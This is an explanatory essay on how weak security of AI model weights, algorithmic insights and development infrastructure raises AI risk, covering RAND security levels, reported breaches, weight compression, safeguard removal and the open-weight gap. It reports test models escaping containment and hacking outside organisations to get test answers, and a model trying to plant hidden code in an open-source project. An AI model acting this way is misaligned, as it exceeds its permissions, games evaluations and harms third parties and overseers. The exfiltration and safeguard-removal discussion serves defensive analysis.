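# How the security of model weights and development infrastructure affects AI risk

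## What needs protecting, and from whom

Developers of advanced AI hold assets that other people may want to steal or sabotage: trained models, research findings, and the computers, code and accounts their staff use. Protecting these assets was long an ordinary commercial matter, like protecting a drug formula. It became an AI safety concern when researchers began to expect models that could help someone make a biological weapon, break into critical infrastructure or speed up AI research itself. A developer can refuse dangerous requests, watch for abuse and withdraw a model that behaves badly, but only for the copies it controls, so poor security may raise the risk of serious harm even when the developer's own methods are good. Whether it does, and by how much, depends on which asset an intruder reaches, what they do with it, and who they are.

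### Model weights

A large language model, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT or Claude, is a neural network that predicts what comes next in a piece of text. It does this through a long series of arithmetic steps, which use billions of adjustable numbers called *model weights*. During training, a cluster of specialised chips runs the network over an enormous body of text, measures the error in each prediction, and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce it. Later rounds of training shape how the model answers users and carries out tasks. After training, the weights contain nearly everything the model has learned. They are stored as a file, and anyone with that file and enough hardware can run the model.

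Someone who steals a model's weights avoids the cost of developing the model, which is far higher than the cost of using it. *Securing AI Model Weights*, by the US research organisation RAND (2024), cited training costs of $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, against a running cost of less than half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is a word or part of one). At that price, GPT-4's training cost would buy more than 15 trillion tokens. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) puts the cost of developing a closed model, whose weights are kept private, at hundreds of millions of dollars.

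The thief still needs chips to run the model, its architecture (the layout of operations into which the weights fit), and some engineering skill. In *Sella Nevo on who's trying to steal frontier AI models* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024), Nevo, who led the RAND study, says these are "fairly small potatoes" compared with the work of producing the weights. That seems right for a single copy answering one group's questions, but thousands of copies doing research around the clock would need a data centre.

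Someone who steals a model can also avoid the developer's controls. The developer monitors use on its own servers, which the thief has no reason to use, and further training can remove the model's trained refusals. The thief also would not face the legal, commercial and reputational pressures that, according to the *International AI Safety Report*, keep leading companies careful.

Defenders do have some advantages. The weights of a leading model run to terabytes, so an unauthorised copy is easier to notice in transit than a stolen memo, and most staff need only to use the model, not to read the file. A company can therefore keep a few copies on guarded servers and let very few people near them. Nevo illustrated why the number of people matters. Suppose fifty employees can read the weights and the company is 98 percent sure of each. The chance that all fifty stay honest is 0.98 to the fiftieth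 power, or about 36 percent, so the chance of a leak is about 64 percent. The calculation assumes the employees act independently, and the result depends heavily on the starting figure. At 99.9 percent confidence in each employee, the risk falls to about 5 percent, and nobody can measure confidence in a colleague that finely. RAND's experts disagreed about the remedy. Some insisted that access must be cut to the low tens of people, while others called such a cut unnecessary or unworkable.

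### Algorithmic insights

The weights are one finished model, while *algorithmic insights* are the knowledge of how to train better or cheaper ones. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a RAND sequel to the study of weights, includes in this category ideas about training itself, such as the transformer, the network design beneath today's language models. It also includes methods for running a finished model faster or getting better answers out of it, and techniques for improving a model after its main training, such as reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people's ratings of answers steer further training.

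Knowledge of how to train a model is harder to secure than a file. The same training recipe can exist in code, an internal document, slides for management and the memories of a dozen researchers, and securing one of these doesn't protect the others. Engineers need the recipe to do their jobs, so the company can't withhold it from them. Some of the most valuable insights are also short, and participants in RAND's workshop observed that an idea like the transformer could leak through an overheard phone call or a chat at a party. Outsiders can infer some insights from how a product behaves, and stolen weights may reveal others.

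Stolen weights give a thief immediate use of one model, while a stolen insight is useful only to a laboratory with chips, data and engineers, which can apply it to every model it trains from then on. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues point out that a rival that learned the core of reinforcement learning from human feedback before its publication would have had no model to deploy, but could have made all its later models more useful. A terrorist group would presumably want the weights, while a well-funded competitor might prefer the insights, which could save it years of work.

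### Development infrastructure

*Development infrastructure* means the code, data, clusters, accounts and tools a developer uses to train, test and run its models. One reason to protect it is that the weights pass through it. RAND says a model needs protection during training and in four other settings: research on the trained model, the company's internal use, the public service that customers reach over the internet, and installations at other organisations that run the model themselves.

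The infrastructure is also a target. Someone who can edit training data or test software can do damage without stealing anything, and a model with access to its developer's accounts might use them in ways the developer did not intend.

### Theft, tampering and failed containment

Theft deprives the developer of its secrecy. In the best-known public example, which was more a leak than a theft, the weights of Meta's language model Llama spread online in 2023 and nobody could retrieve them. According to Nevo, Meta had been giving the model to almost anyone who asked and planned to publish it anyway, so the episode is better evidence that leaks are irreversible than that they are dangerous. The *International AI Safety Report* identified no confirmed public case of outright weight theft as of December 2025.

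Tampering changes a model without stealing it, so that the model is no longer what its developer believes it to be. In October 2024 ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, confirmed that it had dismissed an intern who had allegedly "maliciously interfered" with the training of its AI models (Fortune, 2024). The company then sued for about $1.1 million. According to TechNode's *ByteDance sues former intern for alleged code tampering* (2024), it alleged that the intern, a doctoral student unhappy with how resources were allocated, had tampered with a research project over two months. ByteDance said that its official projects were not harmed, and the reported allegations don't include copying anything.

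Containment fails when a model reaches systems that its developer meant to keep it out of. OpenAI (2026) disclosed in July that models under internal testing had escaped an isolated environment and broken into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data, to find the answers to a test. Fatimah (2026) reported in *OpenAI says its AI model went rogue and hacked startup* that Hugging Face had already suspected a leading AI laboratory because of the attacker's sophistication. The Center for AI Safety's *Internal Models Escape OpenAI and Anthropic* adds that the models were outside the test environment for several days before OpenAI realised. Anthropic then investigated its own models and found that several had broken into three outside organisations, beginning as early as April.

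No human thief or saboteur took part in those incidents. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) describes misaligned AI systems, whose aims differ from what their developers intended, as "a form of insider threat", and treats the theft of weights, the theft of algorithmic secrets and sabotage as separate security problems. Separating them is useful in practice because a cap on the data that can leave a building hampers copying but does nothing about an employee who edits training code. The cap may not contain a model either, since a model can act on the outside world through an ordinary connection without its weights leaving the building.

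### RAND's attackers and security levels

RAND sorts attackers into five categories of "operational capacity" (OC1 to OC5), based on the people, time and money behind a single operation. It defines a security level for defending against each category, from SL1 to SL5.

| Level | What it should stop | Rough size of the operation | Who might mount it |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateur attempts (OC1) | One person with limited expertise, several days, up to $1,000 | Hobbyists; experienced hackers attacking at random |
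| SL2 | Opportunistic professional efforts (OC2) | One capable professional, several weeks, up to $10,000 | Individual professional hackers; skilled groups on low-priority targets |
| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates and insiders (OC3) | Ten experienced professionals, several months, up to $1 million; or an insider with far fewer means but real access | Criminal gangs, well-resourced terrorists, industrial spies, disgruntled employees |
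| SL4 | Standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions (OC4) | 100 specialists, a year, up to $10 million, with state support | Leading state-sponsored groups and many intelligence agencies |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable institutions (OC5) | 1,000 specialists, several years, up to $1 billion, with access built over decades | The most capable states, for a handful of targets |

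The levels are cumulative. SL1 requires common good practice such as a second login step, and SL2 requires keeping weights off laptops. At SL3 a company runs a programme against insider threats and lets staff reach the weights only through software that resists copying. SL4 isolates the storage and limits in hardware how fast data can leave it. SL5 cuts the stored weights off from outside networks, except where the model is in live use. Measures against insiders start only at SL3, although RAND counts insiders among the biggest risks for a company at SL2. Security reviews have put Anthropic and OpenAI at or just below level three of five, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic and OpenAI Systems Highly Vulnerable to Nation-State Hackers, FT Reports* (2026).

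The assurances are weaker at higher security levels. An SL1 system "can likely thwart" amateurs, whereas an SL5 system "could plausibly be claimed to thwart" most top-priority operations. The benchmarks rest on the judgement of about thirty experts, who largely agreed about SL1 and SL2, differed over the details of SL3, and disagreed deeply about what SL4 and SL5 require. Some thought the SL3 measures would hold off every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder an OC5 operation. The categories also describe one operation at a time, but RAND estimates that the top cyber powers can each mount more than a hundred OC4 operations a year, so a defence that usually holds may still fail over a year. The analysis mostly assumes that the attacker is a foreign state working in secret. A developer has a much harder task if its own government is willing to use force or legal power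 against it.

RAND built the scale for the theft of weights, and it fits other failures less well. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues made a parallel set of levels for insights, and noted that a company might reasonably protect its weights at level four and its insights at level two. Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* widens the aim of SL5 to include malicious modification and sabotage. A misbehaving model fits none of the five categories well. It has no budget or recruits, but it may have an insider's access, and the incidents of 2026 showed that it can have a skilled intruder's abilities.

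The scale grades how well a model is protected, not how much harm its theft would cause. RAND says the levels "do not, in and of themselves, imply what security outcomes are required". The theft of a weak model held at SL1 might matter only to its owner, while the theft of a model that could guide someone in making a pathogen might be a disaster even if the thief had to defeat SL4 to get it. Once a developer has published a model's weights, guarding any particular copy is pointless. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues likewise decline to estimate the impact of stealing any given insight. A low security rating is therefore not enough on its own to show that the risk is high.

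### From a breach to harm

Arguments that weak security raises AI risk share a common form, in which a breach changes what someone can or will do and leads to harm that would not otherwise have occurred. *AI Emergency Preparedness* (2024) gives an early example in a scenario written for the US government. An American developer halts work on a powerful model because its safeguards are not ready. A foreign state steals the weights, probably with an insider's help, and uses the model to build stronger ones. Catastrophe can follow if the state also lacks the safeguards and loses control, or if it finds them and uses the model for military and cyber attacks.

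With other things held equal, the risk that a possible breach adds can be written as

added risk = P(breach) × [P(harm if breached) − P(harm if not breached)]

The difference in brackets is the marginal risk of the breach. It approaches zero if the thief could have downloaded an equally capable model for free, or cannot afford to run the stolen one. Much of the disagreement about security concerns the size of this difference, which evidence that hackers could get in does not settle.

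Weak security can lead to harm through four pathways. One is misuse after proliferation, in which a model spreads to people its developer did not choose and some of them use it to cause harm they could not have caused before. Another is racing, in which stolen weights or insights bring a rival closer to the leader, and one or both then develop faster and with less care. The risk of misuse lasts longer than the effect on racing. Nevo observed that a stolen model loses some of its competitive value as better ones appear, but that a model able to help with something terrible remains able to do so.

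In the lost-oversight pathway, copies of a model run where no responsible party can observe, correct or stop them, whether a thief put them there or the model got out by itself. Tampering doesn't require a copy, because the developer keeps running and trusting a model that somebody else has changed. *Implications of the AI Security Gap*, an essay on how company security affects catastrophic risk, argues that "sabotage is sufficient for catastrophe". If that is correct, a developer's own model could cause a catastrophe even if its weights stayed secret.

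## How exposed AI developers are now

All four pathways begin with a breach, so the risk from each depends on how likely a serious breach is. On 4 December 2026 the Financial Times reported that security reviews had put OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below SL3, the level that should stop criminal gangs and most insiders but not a capable state. If the reviews are right, two of the leading developers can't rely on their security to stop a determined government from stealing their models.

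### What the reviews found

According to *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn* (Faisal, 2026), the newspaper relied on two people familiar with the matter and also quoted Brianna Rosen, who used to work for the US National Security Council and has examined how well the two companies protect themselves. Rosen said the companies were "not even fully at Rand SL-3", which is well below the level needed to resist China. Anne Neuberger, a former US deputy national security adviser, thought the companies' spending on security did not match their statements about AI risks, and said they should have to do more.

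Anthropic replied that RAND had carried out the assessments without access to its internal systems. Reuters could not independently verify the newspaper's report. Anthropic's objection is partly fair. Outside reviewers can study a company's public-facing systems, its published policies and whatever its staff tell them, but they can't test whether its controls hold under attack. They may miss either a protection that the company keeps secret or a hole that nobody inside has noticed. The lack of access therefore makes the rating less certain, but it is no reason to think the rating is too low.

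*OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* (Mehta, 2026) reports that Rosen also argued that the companies would benefit from classified threat assessments and the government's specialised expertise. The companies already seem to be hiring some of that expertise. *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI has recruited from the CIA. It also cites the chief executive of the intelligence firm Strider, who thinks that foreign spies now target big technology companies "in the same way" as countries.

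### What Anthropic concedes

Anthropic's own statements are better evidence than the reviews, because the company knows its systems and has strong commercial reasons to look secure. Its *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, includes an appendix on the security of its weights. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a reading of the document on the cybersecurity blog ai.rud.is, the company designed its protections to stop cybercriminals, politically motivated hackers and corporate spies. It put sophisticated insiders out of scope, along with state attackers who chain together previously unknown software flaws. According to Faisal, Anthropic said this was not good enough for models at least as capable as Claude Opus 4, and that it was investing heavily to improve.

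That scope is roughly RAND's SL3, excluding sophisticated insiders, which is close to where the reviewers placed the company. The agreement matters because the reviewers had no inside access and Anthropic had no reason to confirm their view. Anthropic added that no frontier developer meets the higher bar, but it is a much less authoritative source on its rivals than on itself, and the press accounts give ratings only for OpenAI and Anthropic.

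The protections belong to Anthropic's AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) standard. Anthropic first applied it in May 2025, to Claude Opus 4, as a precaution, because the company could not rule out that the model needed it. It narrowed the standard in the same month. According to Anthropic's (2026) online policy history, the standard had previously excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", and a revised footnote excluded all state-compromised insiders and all sophisticated ones. The company therefore no longer promises to stop these attackers, although the same controls remain in place and may still slow them or catch a clumsy one.

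Outsiders can see what many of the controls are but not how well they work. The August report lists ten, including a cap on how fast data can leave, two-person approval for access to the weights, and monitoring for unusual activity. In the public version, Anthropic blacked out caveats on six of the ten and did not identify which six. A plan from October 2024 also included decoys such as fake model weights, which expose intruders and dishonest employees because honest employees have no reason to open them.

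Anthropic expects model weights to become harder to protect. It keeps adding computing capacity at providers whose own security varies, and it thinks that models are improving faster than defences are maturing, so attackers will have better tools. Stealing the weights also becomes relatively more attractive to anyone who wants a model without its restrictions as the developer checks customers more strictly and makes it harder to train a rival model on its outputs. If this is right, a company that tightens control over the use of its models without also protecting the weights better shifts some of the risk from misuse by customers to theft.

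The report also disclosed Model 2, an internal model that is somewhat more capable than Claude Mythos 5 and that Anthropic does not plan to release. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, a commentary on the report, thezvi (2026) objects that Anthropic still protects Model 2 only to ASL-3, although its theft would be "extremely bad". The objection seems sound, because theft may be the only way to get an unreleased model, whereas a spy can rent a public one and study its answers. The models a company keeps to itself therefore probably attract the most determined attackers.

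### The record of breaches

The *International AI Safety Report* found that no theft of model weights had been publicly confirmed as of December 2025. Press accounts of the reviews a year later also describe exposure rather than theft. However, outsiders have gained access to developers' systems, and insiders have taken other valuable material.

In September 2026, researchers at the security company Hacktron used Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 to help them reach OpenAI's internal systems in under 72 hours. *Claude Opus 5 Helped Researchers Breach OpenAI in 72 Hours* (Jungco, 2026) reports that they combined a flaw in a web forum with a weakness in OpenAI's login system. RAND allows its weakest category of attacker about three days, but these researchers were far more skilled than the amateurs in that category. The intrusion is direct evidence that a private team can quickly get into a leading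 developer's internal systems, but weaker evidence that such a team could steal the weights, because separate controls guard them.

Attackers can also get in through a supplier. In April 2026, contractors at companies that label data for Anthropic exploited a flaw in a data-collection platform and obtained a key to several models, including Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had restricted because of its hacking ability. They had access to Mythos Preview for about two weeks. Anthropic cut off the access within 90 minutes of learning about it, and ai.rud.is reports that the contractors did not reach any weights. In thezvi's view, the main danger was that someone might have used conversations with the model to train another one. Anthropic could end this breach by cancelling a key, but that would not have stopped the contractors from using the weights if they had copied them.

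Insiders have done more documented damage. In January 2026 a federal jury in San Francisco convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets. Ding had copied thousands of pages about the chips and software in Google's AI data centres to a personal account while secretly working with technology companies in China. He began copying in May 2022, and Google discovered it only around the end of 2023. The case shows that a rich and technically expert company can overlook an insider for more than a year. It doesn't show that an employee could take a model's weights in the same way, because the documents concerned development infrastructure.

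AI developers also face attackers who have succeeded against other targets. US officials suspect hackers tied to China of breaching several government agencies with an AI-powered tool called Artex (AsiaOne, *China-linked hackers used AI to breach US agencies, NYT reports*, 2026). The affected systems reportedly include sensitive networks that the CIA and FBI use. These agencies have spent decades defending themselves against foreign spies, and it would be surprising if OpenAI, founded in 2015, or Anthropic, founded in 2021, did better.

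### What the lack of a public theft can show

There is no public case of weight theft, possibly because nobody has stolen a leading model. But a theft may also have gone unnoticed, or a company may have noticed one and kept quiet. The lack of public cases is more reassuring the more likely it is that a theft would have become public.

The lack of public cases of theft is fairly good evidence that no criminal group has taken a leading model, but poor evidence about states. Its strength depends on how likely a theft would be to come to light. As an illustration, an observer who starts with a 50 percent estimate that a theft has happened, and hears of none, should lower it to about 9 percent if nine thefts in ten would come to light, but only to about 44 percent if two in ten would. That share surely differs between thieves. Criminals usually profit from stolen data by selling it or demanding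 a ransom, and either tends to expose the theft. The leak of Meta's Llama in 2023 became known because people shared the files openly. An intelligence service gains most if its victim never finds out.

Developers can miss large failures in their own systems. Anthropic runs filters meant to block help with biological weapons, but between May 2025 and April 2026 they did not run on traffic from its human-feedback contractors. The gap covered about 133 million exchanges, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. The setting that disabled the filters also disabled the log of what they would have flagged, which removed the usual warning. Anthropic's models also had unintended internet access 141,006 times during testing, and thezvi points out that the company did not notice until events at OpenAI prompted it to look back. Neither failure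 involved the weights, which a company presumably monitors more closely than ordinary traffic, but both give reason to doubt that a developer would detect a careful thief.

Companies also keep some breaches secret. Early in 2023 an intruder got into OpenAI's internal messaging system and took details of its technology from staff discussions. OpenAI told its employees but not the public, which learned of the breach from the New York Times in July 2024. A company may stay quiet because its executives fear for their reputation or because investigators want to watch the intruder unnoticed.

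Jacob Coxon, a former Anthropic researcher, claims to be 90 percent sure that Chinese spies work at both OpenAI and Anthropic, according to the Indian newspaper Mathrubhumi (2026). This is a personal estimate and not evidence of any particular spy. But in a company of 2,000 people, the chance of at least one spy reaches 90 percent if each employee has only about a one in 870 chance of being one. A spy may still be unable to copy the weights, because most employees can't read them.

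Perhaps no state has yet tried very hard to steal a model. Attackers who can download a good open-weight model, or train their own on a better model's answers, have less reason to risk stealing one. If so, the clean record would owe more to weak motives than to strong defences, and it would be a poor guide to what happens when a company holds something that nobody can get elsewhere. Anthropic's point about the growing incentive to steal suggests that companies are moving towards that situation.

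On this evidence, a serious breach looks likely if a capable state makes stealing a leading model one of its top priorities, since neither the reviewers nor Anthropic think present defences would reliably stop it. The case is much weaker for criminals. Hacktron's success suggests that they could get inside a developer's network, but there is no public evidence that any criminal has stolen a leading model.

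### The protection that file size gives

A thief who breaks in over the internet has to send the weights out, and the files are very large. Capping the rate at which servers can send out data slows the theft and gives the developer more time to notice it. If a model takes up two terabytes and its servers can send out no more than two megabits a second, which is slower than most home connections, the transfer would take about three months, and the thief would have to go unnoticed for all of it.

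A January 2026 study of weight compression found that the size of the weights gives less protection than these calculations suggest. It estimated that an attacker could make the weights 16 to 100 times smaller before sending them and still recover a working model. In the example above, the transfer would take just under six days at the lower figure and less than one day at the higher, instead of three months, leaving a security team much less time to notice the theft.

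The paper also studied defences. A developer could alter a model so that its weights compress poorly, make the weights harder to find within its systems, or build in a hidden mark that would later identify a stolen copy. The paper favoured the mark, which was effective and cheap. The mark can't stop a theft, because it only helps once someone finds and examines the copy. It might deter a company that fears a lawsuit, but it is unlikely to deter an intelligence service that would run the model in secret.

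A developer can instead lower the cap. If the weights were compressed a hundredfold, the limit in the example would have to fall from two megabits a second to 20 kilobits for stealing them to take three months again. That may be workable for a storage vault that seldom sends anything, but not for the servers that answer customers. A service that writes a trillion tokens a day sends out about four terabytes of text, twice the size of the model in the example, so its developer cannot keep total traffic far below the size of the weights. On those servers, the developer has to monitor the content of outgoing traffic as well as its volume.

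None of this helps against someone who carries a storage device out of the building.

### AI on both sides of an attack

RAND's attacker categories date from 2024, and AI models that can hack have since changed what each category's budget buys. The clearest measurement comes from *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range to date* (2026), by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models. A cyber range is a simulated network for practising attacks. The institute had hardened this one and had not planted a way in, but both OpenAI models did original security research and compromised it without human help in every run they completed. The median cost for GPT-6.2 Astra was $168.

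The models also improved quickly. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to beat the institute's small, weakly defended test network. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which predates the two Astras, never beat the hard network, but by December two models were beating it every time.

The test was easier than a real attack on an AI developer in several ways. Nobody was defending the network while the models worked, whereas a developer has staff and software looking for intruders. A set-up error gave the models more access at the start than the institute intended, and gaining initial access may be the hardest part of a real attack. The institute also switched off the models' safeguards. An ordinary customer would face refusals and account checks, but these would not protect against someone who had stolen a model.

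Even with these allowances, $168 is well within the $1,000 budget that RAND assigns to an amateur. If that sum now buys work that used to need a team of specialists, the same defences that deserved an SL3 rating in 2024 may stop fewer attackers today. RAND would then need to update the budgets in its scale, or each rating would indicate less protection every year.

Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2026), which covers misuse of its models between December 2025 and August 2026, puts less emphasis on AI finding new software flaws than on AI helping attackers work faster, against more targets and with fewer resources. Models sometimes also attack without human instruction. In July 2026 the UK institute deliberately gave several models internet access without their normal safeguards and ran one challenge 122 times. According to ai.rud.is, a model acted against real targets in ten of those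 runs, and in the most serious case Claude Mythos 5 or another model under test tried to insert hidden code into an open-source project. AI developers use a lot of open-source software, so a successful attack of this kind could reach them through code they depend on.

Defenders benefit from the same tools, and a leading developer has some advantages over its attackers. It has its best models before anyone else, it knows its own network, and it can attack that network every night for a few hundred dollars and fix the flaws it finds. Anthropic applied this approach more widely when it withheld Claude Mythos Preview from general release and let selected organisations use it to secure important software. But finding a flaw is often quicker than repairing it on a system that has to keep running, and finding software flaws does little to protect against bribed employees.

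The head start may also be short. In ai.rud.is's opinion, GLM 5.3, which anyone can obtain, is already as capable as the restricted Claude Mythos 5. *OpenAI, Anthropic, tech leaders warn of "limited window" to defend against AI cyber threats* (CBS News, 2026) reported that more than 100 signatories, including OpenAI and Anthropic, warned in an August 2026 open letter of only a "limited window" to prepare. The companies sell security tools as well as models, so they stand to gain from the warning, but the institute's results make it hard to dismiss.

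Developers are also acquiring new secrets worth stealing. On 2 December 2026, the US National Security Agency warned that undisclosed discoveries by leading AI companies threatened widely used encryption. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'* that the two companies confirmed that unreleased models had found the weaknesses. They said they would not publish the methods and would switch their systems to other encryption by mid-2027. A foreign intelligence service that obtained the methods could in theory read large amounts of sensitive data, including messages it intercepted and stored years ago. To do that, it would need only the right research notes, which are much smaller than the weights and which researchers need to be able to read.

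## How stolen models could spread and be misused

The argument that the theft of a model would lead to harmful misuse has five premises:

1. Someone takes the weights of a capable model.
2. The holder can remove the model's safeguards or leave them off.
3. The holder can afford to run the model.
4. The holder wants to cause harm, or passes the model to someone who does.
5. The harm exceeds what other available models allow.

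Current defences probably would not stop a capable state from stealing the weights, but the evidence that criminals could steal them is much weaker. The other premises also depend on who the thief is. Governments, ransomware gangs and terrorist groups would want different things from a model, have different amounts of hardware, and differ in how willing they would be to share the model.

### Leaving the safeguards off

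A thief who copies only a model's weights leaves behind the developer's filters and monitoring, which run as separate software. The model's learned tendency to refuse harmful requests is copied with the weights, but further training can remove it.

The evidence that a thief could remove a stolen model's safeguards comes from open-weight models, since anyone who downloads one has as much control over it as a thief would have. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) report in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* that people have altered thousands of open-weight text models specifically to disable their safeguards. They conclude that enough further training can undo any model's safeguards, so developers can only hope to make the work burdensome. The internet security expert Rescorla (2026) adds in *What policy makers need to know about AI safety and security* that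 current models lose very little of their ability in the process.

Developers can remove dangerous material from the training data so that the model never learns it, a safeguard that a thief can't simply switch off. Casper and colleagues describe mixed results. Some teams greatly reduced what a model knew about biological threats, and one team's filtering used less than 1 percent of the computing power that training took, though it also removed many harmless documents. Another attempt, on OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss, was ineffective. Filtering may also work badly against hacking, because defending software requires much the same knowledge as attacking it.

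A company that sells its model to biologists and security engineers has a commercial reason to leave dangerous knowledge in the model and rely on filters around it. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) notes that several companies released models in 2025 with extra safeguards because their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. A thief would get the weights without any safeguard that sits outside them, so stealing one of today's leading models would almost certainly remove some of its safeguards.

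### Affording to run it

*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a July 2026 study by the UK AI Security Institute, gives an idea of what it might cost to run a stolen model. The institute had models attack a simulated company network of about 20 machines, which it thought would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. At the developers' advertised prices, a run of 100 million tokens cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6 and an estimated $46 with GLM 5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai. A thief would not pay the developer's profit margin but would lack its efficient data centres, so running a stolen model could cost more or less than these prices.

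For someone trying to run a stolen model, getting the hardware is probably a bigger obstacle than the cost of each run, because the whole model has to fit in the chips' memory. A two-terabyte model needs ten chips with 200 gigabytes of memory each. A criminal gang with the million dollars that RAND allows for an SL3 attack could afford them, but a lone extremist would probably have to rent them from a cloud company, which might notice the misuse.

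The shortage of hardware limits the scale of misuse more than it prevents misuse. One copy of a stolen model is enough to advise a group making a weapon. Reading a whole country's messages or attacking thousands of companies at once would require a data centre, which few thieves other than states have.

### Who would use it, and who would pass it on

States have the most uses for a stolen model. Banerjee, in *Why Steal Model Weights?*, a short essay on thieves' motives, mentions mass surveillance and weapons development, and a state could also use the model in its hacking operations. Banerjee thinks a state would be unlikely to publish the weights. Publication would harm its diplomatic relations, and the developer could recognise its own model. Publishing would also give the state's rivals the same advantage. If a state steals a model, most likely one more government has it, and the harm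 depends on what that government wants. The model could still spread further, because the state may protect the weights less well than the developer did.

A state that stole a model could also sell it. Banerjee says another government might pay $100 million or more, but he doubts the weights would be worth much if open-weight models are only a couple of months behind. Selling public access to the model looks even less promising, because a country such as Russia lacks the chips to match OpenAI's prices.

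Criminal groups could profit from a stolen model that helps with hacking and fraud without refusing. They have less reason than a state to keep the weights to themselves, because they could also sell copies, which buyers could then resell. A model stolen by a criminal group might therefore spread further than one stolen by a state, although a sale would make the developer more likely to discover the theft.

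Terrorists who want to kill large numbers of people are the most dangerous potential users of a leading model, but they are also the least able to steal one, so they would probably need someone else to sell or publish it. Banerjee suggests that activists who believe in open models might publish one. An employee who shared that belief and had access to the weights would need much less skill to do this than an outside gang.

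Few groups are both able to steal a leading model and want to cause mass death. For a theft to lead to a bioterrorist attack, the model would have to change hands at least once. Theft could lead more directly to state hacking or surveillance, because the state that stole the model would also be the one using it.

### What the stolen model adds

The marginal risk of a theft depends on what the thief could have used instead. A hosted model is more capable but has safeguards, while an open-weight model is somewhat older but does what its holder wants. A stolen model is as capable as the hosted one and can be used as freely as the open-weight one.

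Open-weight models can already help someone do serious damage. *Open-weight models*, a page of findings from the research group Epoch AI, describes an October 2026 test with the open-weight model GLM 5.3. When the makers of the Firefox browser fix a security flaw, the corrected code is public for a while before users receive the update. GLM 5.3 used such fixes to build working attacks on six releases of the browser, for roughly $1,000 each. Criminals who can do this with a free model have less reason to steal a better one.

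The marginal risk also depends on whether the attacker lacks knowledge or something else, such as materials. Rescorla recalls an experiment in which two physicists designed a plausible nuclear weapon using only published literature. Their design was of little use without nuclear material, which is much harder to get, so a better model would add little to that threat. Many ingredients for chemical and biological weapons are easy to obtain, but the laboratory work is difficult and sometimes dangerous to the people doing it. Some AI models already outperform experts at answering questions about biological laboratory technique. A stolen model would probably add more to the threat from chemical and biological weapons, because it could supply the skilled advice that amateurs lack.

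### How far behind open-weight models are

How much a stolen model adds depends mostly on how far open-weight models trail the best closed ones. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026), whose measurement is the latest and dates from 3 December 2026, counts the days between a closed model reaching a given score and an open-weight model matching it. Epoch AI compares scores on an index that combines many tests, while Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) compares the length of the tasks that models can complete. AISI has measured the gap in hacking ability, as has Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, published by Epoch AI. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, identified the earlier American models that GLM 5.2 matched.

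| Source | Date in 2026 | What it measured | How far behind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raschka | 3 December | General scores | 93 days (Kimi K3.1 Pro); 177 days (Amazon Ergo) |
| Barry | October | Hacking | 6 to 7 months |
| Mozilla | September | Length of tasks | About 4.4 months |
| AISI | July | Hacking | 4 to 7 months |
| CAISI | July | General ability; hacking | About 6 months; about 4 months |
| Epoch AI | January to May | General index | 4 months on average |

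The estimates range from about three months to seven, partly because the groups define catching up differently. Epoch AI considers an open-weight model to have caught up when tests no longer show that the closed model is better. If it required the open-weight model to score higher, its average would rise from four months to six. The difference between the two models in Raschka's measurement matters less for misuse, because an attacker can download whichever open-weight model is best. The relevant figure for misuse is therefore 93 days, for Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot AI.

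It is unclear whether the gap in hacking ability is closing. AISI found that the gap was six to ten months through most of 2025 and then narrowed to four to seven months, but Barry's later estimate is at the upper end of that range. Barry's result also counts against the opinion of the security blog ai.rud.is that GLM 5.3 is already as capable as Claude Mythos 5, because Mythos 5 came out in June 2026, more recently than the models GLM 5.3 matched on this measure.

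Epoch AI gives two reasons why its estimate may be too low. Open-weight models tend to do worse on private tests than on public ones, plausibly because their developers work harder at the public ones. The index also leaves out models that the leading companies have not released. Lambert (2026), in *Reading today's open-closed performance gap*, objects that a single number hides which abilities the open-weight models have matched. This is a serious problem for estimating the risk of misuse, since an attacker needs a particular ability rather than a good average. AISI warns that its results on hacking can't be used to infer other abilities, and none of these measurements gives a separate figure for biology.

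An average can also hide sudden jumps. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 showed some of the largest gains in hacking ability that AISI had seen. AISI said the gap it measured did not predict whether open-weight models would repeat those gains. CAISI fully assessed GLM 5.2, then the best open-weight model at hacking, and found it significantly less capable than the strongest closed American models. A thief who stole a model just after such a jump would gain abilities that open-weight models might take longer than usual to match.

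### Months of access

The timing of a theft matters as much as the size of the gap. Suppose that a developer finishes a model in month 0 and that an open-weight model of equal ability appears in month 7. If someone steals the closed model in month 1, they have six months of a capability that they could not otherwise have had. If they steal it in month 6, they have one. After month 7 the theft gives them nothing that they couldn't download. In general,

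months of extra access = month of the open equivalent − month of the theft

or zero if the theft comes later. If the thief is equally likely to succeed at any time in the seven months, the average is three and a half.

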